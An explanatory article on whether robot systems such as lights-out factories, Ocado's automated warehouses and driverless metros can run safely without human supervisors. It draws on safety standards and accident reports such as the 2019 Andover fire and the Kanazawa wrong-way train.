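# Whether robot systems can run safely without human supervisors or a human control layer

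## What it means for robots to run without human supervisors

A robot system runs without human supervisors when no person has the job of watching it or answering its requests, on site or from a distance. Some factories, trains, vehicle fleets and spacecraft partly meet this definition. They run for hours or weeks with nobody watching each machine, though staff elsewhere may still oversee the whole system or answer its calls for help. The human control layer is the means by which people can see what state a system is in, stop it, send it elsewhere, repair it or give it different work. This layer can exist while nobody is using it. Whether a system without supervisors could stay safe if it also lacked this layer is a harder question.

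Whether a robot can run safely without human supervisors depends on the machine and on what people mean by "safe" and "no humans". In 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) met robotics experts to learn how people keep control of civilian machines, so that it could apply the lessons to weapons. Its report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), offers no universal model. People need more direct control as the task and surroundings become more complex, especially where a failure could kill or injure someone. An aircraft autopilot works in fairly predictable airspace and a self-driving car works in traffic, so what holds for one may not hold for the other.

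### What counts as safe

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for the drafters of other standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a system that engineers call safe can still carry some danger. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context. ISO/IEC ask drafters to review that level when better technology becomes affordable. The definition does not mention human supervision. The guide lists supervision as one of many ways to reduce risk, along with training and protective devices, and gives first priority to designs that remove or reduce the hazard.

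A clean record is weak evidence that a system has reached the tolerable level of risk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic standard for machine designers, warns against inferring low risk from an absence of accidents. This applies to any unattended system with a short history and no accidents. The draft counts only injury to people as harm, while the 2014 guide also counts damage to property and the environment. The broader definition is more useful for railways, ports and power networks.

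A robot system can keep people safe without keeping its service running. If every robot in a warehouse freezes in place, the warehouse may be safe, but it ships nothing. ISO tells designers to put a machine's safety ahead of its ability to do its job, followed by usability and cost. But stopping a machine can create a hazard when people's safety depends on its service, as with a pump that keeps a mine dry or a fan that clears smoke from a tunnel.

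### Three meanings of "no humans"

Running without human supervisors can mean that nobody is present, as in an unattended factory. The trade-press article *What Makes a Robot Truly Autonomous?* (Singh, 2026) describes a scale for farm robots based on how often a person must step in. At one of the upper levels, the supervisor is off site and someone needs to visit only every three days.

Running without human supervisors can also mean that nobody is watching. *J3016* (2021), the driving automation vocabulary from the engineering society SAE International, defines remote assistance as "event-driven" advice from a distant person to a vehicle that still steers and brakes itself. In one of its examples, a driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Nobody needed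 to watch the car until it stopped. Waymo's robotaxis get this kind of help.

In the strictest sense, running without human supervisors means that nobody can intervene. The clearest example is an anti-personnel landmine, which detonates when enough weight presses on it. Whoever laid it cannot know who will set it off or when, and cannot stop the detonation remotely. The harm to civilians led to a treaty ban in 1997.

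Robots often run with no one present or paying attention, but rarely with no one able to intervene. According to the ICRC, civilian robots that perform safety-critical tasks generally have a human override, and in 2019 operators supervised almost all autonomous weapons then in use in real time. Spacecraft and deep-sea robots come closer than most machines to being out of reach because signals take too long for anyone to steer them directly, but their operators still supervise them and send new instructions. Being present doesn't guarantee control either, since a passenger in a driverless car may have no way to steer or brake it.

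### The five functions of a control layer

A full control layer lets people see the system's state, stop it, redirect it, restart or repair it, and change its task. Machines can take over parts of each of these functions, but much more of some than others.

Software can fairly easily share the work of watching a robot. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous sites, describes runtime monitors, which compare a component's behaviour with what its designers expected. When the two differ, the monitor can log the event, alert an operator or trigger a remedy by itself. It should be simpler than the component it checks, and it may need separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable both. It cannot check behaviour for which the designers never wrote down an expectation.

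Machines can also handle many shutdowns automatically, provided designers can specify the triggers in advance. A fail-safe can shut a robot down when it malfunctions or detects an unfamiliar environment. But if the robot misclassifies its surroundings and this doesn't trigger the fail-safe, it keeps running, and only a person with a stop control can halt it.

A highly automated car plans its own way around ordinary obstacles, but it may need a person to redirect it around harder ones. In one of SAE International's examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks that it cannot get past, so a remote person supplies a new path and the car drives it.

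Restarting and repairing are the hardest tasks to hand over. One level of the farm scale that Singh describes needs a person only every eight hours, to change batteries and make repairs. In SAE International's example, a vehicle switches to a backup computer so that it can stop safely, but someone still has to repair it. Restarting is also risky. ISO lists the return of power after an interruption among the causes of unexpected start-up, and under a US industrial-robot standard that the ICRC cites, an emergency stop stays active until someone resets it by hand.

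Software can already choose which task a robot does. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that delays cleaning because someone in the house is asleep. Fleet software can also dispatch many vehicles through a day of trips. But people chose the priorities behind these decisions, and whether they should ever give up the power to revise those priorities is more a question of authority than of engineering.

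### Basic terms

Below, emergency stop, interlock and common-cause failure mean nearly what they do in ISO's draft, and minimal risk condition and operating domain mean nearly what they do in SAE International's vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A condition in which a system can stay without causing harm until help comes | A robot arm loses power and keeps its grip on the engine block it was lifting |
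| Minimal risk condition | The stable, stopped condition for an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip | A port truck with a failed sensor parks at the side of the haul road |
| Emergency stop | A control that halts hazardous motion and takes priority over other functions | A worker hits the red button beside a welding cell |
| Interlock | A device or logic that prevents a hazardous action unless set conditions hold, with no human decision | A press cannot close while its guard door is open |
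| Operating domain | The places, conditions and tasks for which designers built and tested a system | A truck runs only by day, on set roads between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away |
| Watchdog timer | A clock that triggers a preset response when an expected signal does not arrive | A warehouse cart brakes after half a second without a signal from the traffic computer |
| Escalation | Passing a problem from the robot to another machine, a remote person or people on site | A picking robot drops the same box three times, and the fleet software alerts a technician |
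| Common-cause failure | One fault or mistaken assumption that disables several supposedly separate parts at once | A dead battery takes out a crane's brake controller and its backup together |

A safe state is a stricter standard than a minimal risk condition. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, treats a system as being in a safe state only if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition only in terms of reducing the risk of a crash, and accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path as one form of it, so a vehicle in a minimal risk condition can still be in somebody's way. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the operating domain among the typical reasons for such a stop. The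 right place to stop varies. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor stops at once.

An emergency stop requires a single human action, while an interlock triggers automatically. Under the US standard, a robot in autonomous mode must also make an emergency stop if a person enters its fenced area. This works as an interlock because nobody has to command the stop. If a factory removed its emergency stop buttons but kept its interlocks, it would still have protection against the hazards its designers foresaw, but workers could no longer stop a robot when an unforeseen hazard arose.

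### Loops and levels

Another set of terms describes the person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. Some border sentry guns, for example, pick out a target by themselves but need an operator's authorization to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or watches the machine's actions.

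The ICRC holds that on-the-loop supervision requires the operator to have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to act, and a mechanism for acting, such as a communication link or physical controls. An operator with a stop button but only half a second's warning doesn't have enough time. Controls can also be present when nobody is supervising. A paint shop that runs out of the loop all night may still have a stop button on the wall and a screen that lists its faults. One machine can also have several loops. A dispatcher who chooses a driverless truck's next dock is in the planning loop but not the steering loop.

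"Level of autonomy" is a separate concept, and there is no agreed scale for it. The first scale, from 1978, was for remotely controlled undersea machines, and engineers have since drawn up others for cars, spacecraft and robots in general. SAE International's well-known scale runs from 0 to 5 and sorts driving systems by how the work of driving is divided between person and machine, including who must respond when something fails. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but designers decide whether a user may take over. A Level 4 truck can therefore have a working steering wheel or no way for anyone aboard to drive it. Either kind of truck can still have a control layer, because a fleet operator may arrange remote help, repair the vehicle and switch the driving system off at the end of service.

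So a robot at a higher level does not necessarily have a thinner control layer, and may have a thicker one. According to Singh, the farm robots that go three days between visits depend on reliable infrastructure and strong remote connections. A landmine, by contrast, is about as crude as a machine can be, yet it acts entirely by itself and has no control layer.

### Three positions

One position is that every robot system needs a human control layer, however good its automation becomes. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe "human controllability as a prerequisite", meaning that people must be able to understand a system, intervene in it and answer for what it does.

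A more conditional view is that the need for a human control layer depends on the task, the surroundings and whether the robot can reach a safe state unaided. A robot might then do without some or all of that layer in a sealed cell, but it could not on a public street.

Another view is that human intervention can make a system less safe, because a person may act too late, misjudge the machine's condition or stop it at a dangerous moment. SAE International accepts that, to reduce the risk of a crash, designers of highly automated vehicles may bar users from taking over.

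## Factories and warehouses where robots work without people

A lights-out factory can run in the dark because nobody inside needs to see. It is about the easiest place for robots to work without supervisors, since most of the machines stay in one spot, the parts come in known shapes, and a fence keeps people away from the moving arms. Three well-known examples all have people working in them: FANUC's plants in Japan, the Philips plant in Drachten, the Netherlands, and Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing's Changping district.

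### What runs unattended, and who watches

FANUC makes industrial robots and the computer controllers for machine tools, and it uses its own robots to build more of them. It is famous largely for the claim that the robots can run untended for 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023), a trade-magazine article, attributes that figure and an output of 50 robots in 24 hours only to "one estimate". FANUC makes a more modest claim in *Introduction of Factories*, which describes unmanned operation of its machining shops for "long hours, including nights and weekends".

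The work done during unattended hours is mostly cutting metal parts. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that opened near Mount Tsukuba in 2018 and has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A robot finds a part with a camera, grips it and loads it into a machine tool. If the camera fails to find the part, the robot tries again, so that a small stoppage doesn't end a long unattended run. Driverless carts link the stages from delivery to inspection. FANUC admits that checking screws and inspecting parts by eye are still hard to automate. In its assembly shops, workers build spindles and fit heavy parts alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to share a workspace with people.

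FANUC monitors the state of its machines over a network, but its descriptions don't identify who reads the data, where they sit or who makes the repairs. At Tsukuba, the company controls temperature and humidity partly to prevent heatstroke, so people must spend a fair amount of time there. Gary Zywiol, a vice president of FANUC's American branch, told the engineering magazine Design World that the company turns off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights, which may have been true of some building at some time.

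Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic valves and actuators, had been running unattended lathes at night for 18 years when Machine Design described its methods. The day shift sets up each job, checks that the parts come out right and leaves the machine to run overnight or through the weekend. In the early years, a stopped machine telephoned somebody at home, who drove in to restart it. Operators now check a dashboard on their phones and decide whether the fault is worth a trip. If the machine had only two hours of work left, they may leave it until morning. Nobody is in the building and often nobody is watching, but people can still check the machine's state and come in to fix it.

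The Philips plant in Drachten has a small human staff. Markoff (2012) reported in *Skilled work, without the worker* that 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers there, three shifts a day and every day of the year. The arms moved so fast that Philips put them in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand. Markoff did not separate the workers who supervised the robots from those who repaired them, but the supervisors worked on site.

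The manager of the Drachten line told Markoff that its machines could make any consumer device in the world. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a project description from a European association for manufacturing research, describes the shaver lines as fast and efficient, but says that the order of the steps cannot change and the parts can differ only slightly in shape. This inflexibility is a commercial weakness, though it probably makes the robots easier to leave alone, since they rarely handle anything new. Philips still employs 1,700 people in the town, according to NL Times' *Philips announce plans to cut 400 jobs at Drachten factory*, but some of them make other products. The cuts are planned because Philips is moving production of baby bottles and pacifiers elsewhere, not because robots are replacing the remaining supervisors.

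Xiaomi opened its Changping factory in 2024. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, claimed in a video quoted by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated". That figure covers only the key processes. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone In Mere Seconds* reports that the company's own figure for the whole production line is 81%, and that people still supervise and maintain it. Workers also load components into the machines that make the circuit boards and move finished phones to packaging, according to Duc (2026) in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. New Atlas found a few people in gowns and caps in a "war room" in another company video, so at least some of the supervision happens on site.

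Nearly everything known about Changping comes from Xiaomi's statements and pictures, and the company's figures are not very consistent. A capacity of 10 million phones a year would mean making one about every three seconds, day and night. Duc repeats a company figure of six seconds, and SlashGear calls an earlier claim of one phone per second an exaggeration. The factory's software takes readings from tens of thousands of sensors and uses them to adjust production. For example, it changes the pressure of a glue pump when the weather makes the glue thicker. This is easy to mistake for a safety system, but a factory can make such adjustments very well without being any better than others at detecting a fire.

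By 2026, examples of lights-out plants were easier to find than a count of them. In 2023, Machine Design described factories automated from end to end as the exception, and Xiaomi's 81% suggests that even a new showpiece plant was not fully automated. Xiaomi has since presented an automated warehouse in Wuhan that handles 90,000 units a day, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi's Wuhan "Dark Factory"* (2026), but this is one more example from one company. Unattended shifts seem to be more widespread than unattended factories. At Athena 3D, a printing firm in Arizona, a robot arm removes finished jobs from a 3D printer overnight and inserts a clean print bed, which frees technicians for quality control and maintenance.

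### How a fenced cell keeps people safe

These plants stay safe mainly by keeping people away from moving machinery, an approach that would work just as well with robots of very little intelligence.

A fence or a glass wall puts the arm out of reach. Staff enter through a door with an interlock. When someone opens it, a switch breaks a safety circuit, which cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints still. Designers place the door far enough away that the arm stops before a person walking in could touch it. Closing the door does not restart the robot. Someone has to leave the cell, check that nobody else is inside and press a reset button outside the fence.

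If a gripper drops a part or a sensor fails, the controller may retry a few times and then halt the cell. At Fabco-Air, a camera checks parts as they come off the lathe, and the system can shut the machine off if a broken tool is producing bad parts. Nobody has to judge whether the fault is dangerous, because a stopped cell with no one inside is normally harmless, so operators at home can check a stopped lathe on their phones and go back to sleep.

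To make the stop itself harmless, designers have to ensure that the arm keeps its grip and allow for compressed air and raised loads, which can still move after the motors have stopped. Engineers can work through these cases in advance because the cell holds the same equipment every night.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. One covers the robot as its maker sells it, and the other covers the finished installation, including the fence, doors and controls around the arm. The 2025 revision, which replaced the 2011 edition, gives more detailed requirements for the reliability of safety functions. It also includes the guidance on collaborative robots, which ISO had previously published separately. When people and a robot share a workspace, the designer has to replace the fence with other protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone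 comes too close, or a limit on how hard the arm can press against a person.

Driverless trucks cannot be fenced in, because they have to carry loads from place to place. ISO 3691-4 covers both the trucks and the preparation of the areas where they run. A truck that shares an aisle with people must be able to detect a person in its path and stop. If the aisle is too narrow for a person to stand clear, the site needs further precautions, such as a lower speed or a ban on entry. A truck can therefore depend on its sensors much more than a fenced arm does. The standard is engineering practice rather than law, although machinery law may refer to such standards.

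### When people go inside

Fencing works as long as people stay outside it, but a robot cell eventually needs someone inside to clear a jammed part, replace a worn gripper, or clean a camera. For most of these jobs, a technician can let the interlock cut the power and then lock it off so that nobody else can turn it back on. Other jobs need the power on. For example, a technician may have to stand near an arm and watch it move to find out why it keeps missing its target. ISO 10218 provides a manual mode for this, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds down a switch. In this mode, safety depends on an attentive person with a control in hand.

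The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a national count of deaths at work. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* reports that a robot struck the worker in 78% of the cases, "often" while the robot was undergoing maintenance. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. The magazine links most of the deaths to maintenance but does not give the exact share. The 78% figure should not be used as that share because it also includes workers struck at other times.

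Forty-one deaths over 26 years is fewer than two a year, but measuring the danger of entering a cell also requires knowing how often people did so. The total also seems to depend on what counts as a robot-related death. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier figure from the same institute of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more in a shorter period. Most of the years in both counts came before mobile robots were common in warehouses.

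Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because factories usually fence stationary arms, and a fence doesn't protect a technician who is already inside it. Mobile machines without fences can also endanger people working close to them. In Washington state, an autonomous forklift struck workers who were dealing with a piece of plastic that interfered with it, according to Business Insurance.

Running a plant without people at night therefore has mixed effects on the risk to workers. Fewer people are near the robots most of the time, and workers have less reason to enter the cell when a robot clears a fault by itself. FANUC presents its automatic retries as a way to keep production going, and they should also save technicians some trips into the cell. However, the remaining visits are more likely to involve a machine in an unusual condition. A worker called in at 3 a.m. may also have fewer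 colleagues nearby to press the stop button if something goes wrong.

Even a factory that needs no supervisors has good reason to keep a human control layer. Suppose a company fitted interlocks but gave people no way to isolate the power, reset the cell or move the arm slowly by hand. The robots might run safely until the first serious jam. Then either the cell would stay stopped for good, or a technician would have to repair it without the controls that make repair reasonably safe.

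### The fires at Andover and Erith

Fencing robots off and cutting their power protects people from being hit. But a robot can be dangerous even when it isn't moving, as the British online grocer Ocado found out in 2019.

Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in the south of England, stored groceries in two blocks called grids instead of along the usual aisles. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), a report by the county's chief fire officer, describes one grid at room temperature and one chilled, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Robots drove on top of the grids and picked groceries from below. FIRE Magazine's *Robot wars* explains that software that Ocado compares to air traffic control directed the robots by radio to prevent collisions at speeds of up to four metres per second. When a robot's battery ran low, it went to a rest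 spot and charged itself.

The chief fire officer's July report said there were over 500 robots, and a second report in September, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), said over 1,000. The two reports may have counted different areas, since The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse 'hampered' firefighters* reported 1,110 robots at the site and 600 in the area of the fire.

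The fire broke out early on 5 February 2019. The fire service worked out the sequence of events partly from Ocado's camera footage.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electric arc starts a fire as a robot charges |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detection system has missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon after | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes while they try to deal with the fire themselves |
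| About 02:40 | Staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service, about an hour after ignition |

An electrical fault in a battery charging unit set a robot's plastic lid on fire, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado told Logistics Manager that it had used this first-generation charger only at Andover.

The building had a detection system that tested air samples for signs of fire, but it failed to give the early warning it should have. The ambient grid, where the fire began, apparently lacked the heat sensors that the chilled grid had, since Ocado later told Logistics Manager that it intended to add them there. A camera had the ignition in view, but 34 minutes passed before anyone acted, so the camera was no use as a safeguard without a person or a program to respond to its pictures.

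People both helped and did harm in this fire. An engineer noticed what the automatic system had missed, and the fire would presumably have burned for longer undetected otherwise. Staff then switched off the sprinklers, the one automatic protection that was working. The fire grew significantly in the five minutes they were off, and the chief fire officer called the shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to perform as designed. The sprinklers were meant to hold a fire in check until the fire service arrived, but nobody called the fire service until about half an hour after the engineer's discovery. The case is stronger evidence than most for the view that people make automated systems less safe, but it also shows what happens when the automation fails and the person who could have noticed comes by half an hour late.

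By the time crews arrived, the fire was deep inside a dense block of goods. Ocado had not designed the grids for human access, and the warehouse had no openings high up, to protect the groceries. Andover also lacked the forklift aisles that separate the racks in an ordinary warehouse. According to FIRE Magazine, firefighters drilled into the building and poured water in from above, and part of the roof collapsed. They also had to keep the fire away from a three-ton tank of ammonia used for refrigeration, and nearly 100 people had to leave their homes. Although the sprinkler system won an award in 2018, the fire service had visited during construction and raised concerns about whether it could fight a fire there.

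Even with the fire service on site, the state of the fire was hard to judge. On 6 February, Ocado Group told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and had spread overnight. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked there over four days, using foam, water jets and high-pressure lances, but the building was a total loss. The September report concluded that no other outcome had been possible, given the late call and the sprinkler shutdown. That conclusion deserves some caution because the fire service was partly judging its own work, though it fits with how little the firefighters could reach.

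It is unclear whether anyone stopped the other robots. FIRE Magazine writes, without naming a source, that measures to shut down operations came quickly. Some firefighters told The Times that robots kept moving on the grid while crews fought the fire. If those firefighters were right, the people on the scene had no working way to stop the robots when they needed one, and had to avoid them in the smoke.

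The arrangement for keeping people away from the robots also kept firefighters away from the fire. A working stop would have made the grid safer to approach, but it would not have put out the fire. The robot that started it was charging, so it was very likely already standing still and would have looked safe by the usual test for a robot in a cage. A stopped robot still has a battery, a plastic shell and, unless someone has cut the supply, a live charger. In a grid packed with groceries, a safe state therefore also requires something to detect heat or smoke, disconnect the chargers and let water reach the goods.

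The second fire began differently. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The company did not explain why the traffic software, which is meant to prevent collisions, had failed, or how staff learned of the fire. It reported that the sprinklers came on and that the damage covered less than 1% of the grid, and it gave much of the credit to fire protection added after a 2019 review. The warehouse was partly back in operation two days later.

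Ocado's explanation is plausible, but the two fires differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The Erith fire broke out in the middle of the day, with about 800 people in the building, so people may have had more chances to notice it. Everyone got out before fire crews arrived, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records no reports of injuries. The Brigade described the fire as deep-seated and challenging. It took the call at 12:42 and sent around 100 firefighters, who brought the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning.

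## Driverless metros and freight trains

Like a fenced robot cell, a driverless metro relies on keeping people out of the machine's way, but it also carries passengers. Cities have run driverless metros for more than 40 years, the longest public record of any unattended vehicle. Railway Technology dates the first line to 1981, in Kobe, Japan.

### The four grades of automation

Railway engineers use four grades of automation, GoA1 to GoA4, to describe how much of the work a train does by itself.

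| Grade | Driving | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver controls the train, and automatic protection brakes if the driver breaks a limit | A driver |
| GoA2 | The train runs itself between stations | A driver in the cab, who starts the train and watches the track |
| GoA3 | The train runs itself | An attendant, who works the doors and can drive in an emergency |
| GoA4 | The train runs itself and works its own doors | None required |

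London's Victoria line has had trains that drive themselves between stations since 1968, with an operator in the cab.

Up to GoA2, someone at the front can see a person on the track and brake. At GoA3 nobody has to sit there, so the railway must either keep the track clear or detect what is on it. At GoA4 there is also no one on board to free a jammed door, put out a small fire or drive a faulty train slowly to the next platform. Passengers can call for help, but it has to come from outside the train.

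### From train detection to the control centre

The rubber-tyred trains on the 10.8-kilometre Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama have run without crew since 1994. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes the line's controls in detail because of an accident there in 2019.

The equipment must first locate each train. The line's track is divided into sections, each with a loop of wire. Antennas at both ends of a train signal to these loops as the train enters and leaves a section. On many newer metros, trains instead transmit their position continuously by radio.

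Each train has to stay far enough back to stop before it reaches the one ahead. Its stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate at which they slow it. A metro train at 72 km/h covers 20 metres each second. If its brakes take a second to act and then slow it by one metre per second every second, it travels 20 metres before they act and another 200 before it stops. Engineers add a margin for slippery track and errors in position. If the track is divided into fixed sections, a following train has to stay out of the whole section that the first one occupies. Trains can run closer together if they report their positions by radio, because the protected zone can then move along behind the first train.

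Two systems use this information. Automatic train operation drives the train, including stopping it at the platform. Automatic train protection compares the train's speed with a limit received from the track and brakes if the train is going too fast, without needing approval from a driver or the control centre. On the Victoria line's first automatic trains, losing the safety signal from the rails also opened a valve that stopped the train.

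Train protection keeps trains apart, but it doesn't protect someone who falls off a platform. Many driverless lines therefore prevent falls with platform doors, which open only when a train is standing behind them. A railway can also install sensors that detect intruders. Nuremberg uses cameras and radar at its platforms and sensors that react when someone enters the tunnel, according to Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles*. Sensors don't prevent a fall, so they help only if the next train is still far enough away to stop.

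In the control centre at Kanazawa, one dispatcher monitors the power supply and other facilities, and two more monitor every train and station. They can stop one train or all of them, operate the platform gates and make announcements. Only three of the stations have staff. Remote control also creates a target for attackers. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by the metro operator RATP Dev, warns that greater connectivity increases exposure to cyber threats.

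In normal service, automatic systems keep trains a safe distance apart, limit their speed and prevent them from leaving with their doors open, without any human decision. People always decide when passengers should walk out of a stranded train, how to deal with a fire and how to recover a train that cannot move. These decisions depend on circumstances that a designer can't fully list in advance. For instance, it may be safer for a train that catches fire in a tunnel to continue to the next station than to stop.

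Evacuation is harder without a crew. In *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake*, Ishida and Ogawa (2024) examine the derailment of a driverless train in Japan and ask how to keep passengers safe in emergencies on such trains. A passenger who climbs out may step onto a raised track with a live power supply, so someone has to cut the power and stop the other trains first.

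### How many there are, and how safe they are

*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a count by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), found that 60 cities had at least one GoA4 line at the end of 2023. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of all metro track. They made up 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 115 lines. Five years earlier, there were 64 lines in 42 cities, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). More automated lines have opened since 2023, including six in Riyadh.

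Counts of the total length of driverless metro lines differ. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* gives 1,686 km for 2023, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. The counts may define "metro" differently, since the larger one includes some monorails and people movers.

It is much harder to say whether these lines are safer than lines with drivers. Intelligent Transport's *Championing the case for automated metros*, an older article in favour of them, claims an impressive safety record with only one serious operational incident. But it excludes incidents on platforms and tracks, which may cause most of the harm. In European figures for 2016 that Stene (2018) presents, most people killed or injured in railway accidents were struck by moving trains or hurt at level crossings, rather than in collisions or derailments. The figures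 cover railways in general, and metros rarely have level crossings, but they still suggest that counting only train crashes misses many deaths and injuries.

Deaths on a well-run metro are also too rare for a short record to show whether driverless trains are safer. TfL's *Rail customer safety update* (2025), from the authority that runs the London Underground, reports 0.0017 deaths per million journeys in 2023/24, or about one in 590 million. Nuremberg's two driverless lines carry around 200,000 people on a working day. Even if every day were that busy, they would carry about 73 million people a year and, at London's rate, have one death every eight years on average. A decade without deaths would be only weak evidence that they were safer than London's lines.

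Driverless lines also tend to be newer and to have platform doors, which a city could install on a line with drivers, so a lower death rate wouldn't show that removing the driver had helped. Railway Technology's *London Underground* describes a case that seems to favour drivers. According to the head of the train drivers' union, a driver taking a last look before leaving saw a child's hand reaching up from the track, although the automatic devices showed the platform as clear. London Underground's Nigel Holness replied that nobody could compare the two systems because a driverless network would have a completely different design. That is a fair point, since full-height platform doors would probably have kept the child off the track. But the case is a good argument against removing drivers from an old line without rebuilding it.

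### The wrong-way train at Kanazawa

At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita, the northern terminus of the Kanazawa line, in the wrong direction. Eight seconds later it hit the buffer at the end of the track at about 25 km/h. The buffer's designers had assumed a maximum of 10 km/h. Seventeen passengers were hurt, 12 of them seriously enough to need more than 30 days of treatment.

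A broken wire caused the accident. Two wires carried the direction signal to the motor controllers, one for outbound trips and one for inbound. If neither wire was live, the controllers kept to the last direction they had received. The outbound wire had been rubbing against the rough edge of a steel part, probably since the manufacturer built the train in 2013. It broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident, and the train kept running normally.

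| Stage | Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction in memory | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound trip, before the break | Live | Dead | Outbound | Correct |
| Same trip, after the break | Dead | Dead | Outbound | Correct |
| Return to Shin-Sugita | Dead | Live | Inbound | Correct |
| Departure at 20:15 | Dead | Dead | Inbound | Wrong way |

Three safeguards could have prevented the crash. Before departure, the station equipment checked that the train had set itself to run outbound. But the train's reply came from a different pair of wires, which selected the leading car and were working. An earlier design would have used the wires that ran to the motors. The operator and the manufacturer changed it because a train sometimes has to back up slightly to line up with the platform gates, which would have caused false errors under the earlier design.

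The train also had a detector for backward movement, which compared the direction the wheels were turning with the direction command. Because both wires were dead, the detector had no command to compare. The same broken wire therefore sent the train the wrong way and disabled the device that might have detected the error, a clear example of a common-cause failure.

The last safeguard was a low speed limit near the buffer. The train received speed limits through the antenna in its leading car, which was now at the back. When the other end hit the buffer, the antenna was still 86 millimetres short of the section with the lower limit, so the train protection still allowed 40 km/h and did not brake. The emergency brake came on only because the impact jolted a door open.

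The dispatchers had no chance to prevent the crash because no alarm came up before departure. They learned of it from the emergency brake signal and a passenger's call, and then stopped all the other trains. Station staff boarded at 20:18, and rescuers had brought out all the injured by 20:56. Shin-Sugita was one of the three stations with staff, which helped, but there were too few of them to keep track of who had gone to hospital.

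A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving backwards, and eight seconds should have been enough to brake, so the accident is evidence that a railway loses a safeguard when it removes the driver. But better engineering could have prevented the crash without putting anyone on board. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that ordinary trains generally cannot apply power when the direction wire is broken, and that the line's older driverless trains would not have moved either. Six other Japanese operators of uncrewed lines compared several direction signals and held the train if the signals did not match.

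The engineers missed the danger despite 32 design review meetings between the operator and manufacturer and another 31 design meetings that included the equipment makers. The operator thought the train's manufacturer was responsible for the whole design, while the manufacturer thought each equipment maker was responsible for its own device's safety. The maker of the motor controllers assumed that another circuit would check the direction before sending power. The maker of the backward-movement detector considered it a secondary function, but the train's manufacturer considered it essential. Each part had worked on other trains, but nobody had worked out what the parts would do together when a wire broke. Routine inspection didn't help because the wire was hard to see, and a monthly check 11 days before the crash had rated the wiring as good.

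After the accident, the operator changed the software so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two direction wires is live. The station equipment now receives the direction from those same wires, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both are dead. The operator also checked the wiring on every train of that type, added protection around it and carried out a hazard analysis of the automatic system. The manufacturer began to photograph and inspect wiring before other parts covered it. These changes improve the automation or the way people build and check it, without putting a driver back on the train.

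### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto uses a system called AutoHaul to run iron-ore trains without drivers in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Controllers oversee them from Perth, more than 1,000 km away. The trains carry no passengers and mostly cross empty country, but they are far harder to stop than a metro train. If a loaded train slowed at a tenth of the rate in the metro example, it would need about two kilometres to stop from the same speed.

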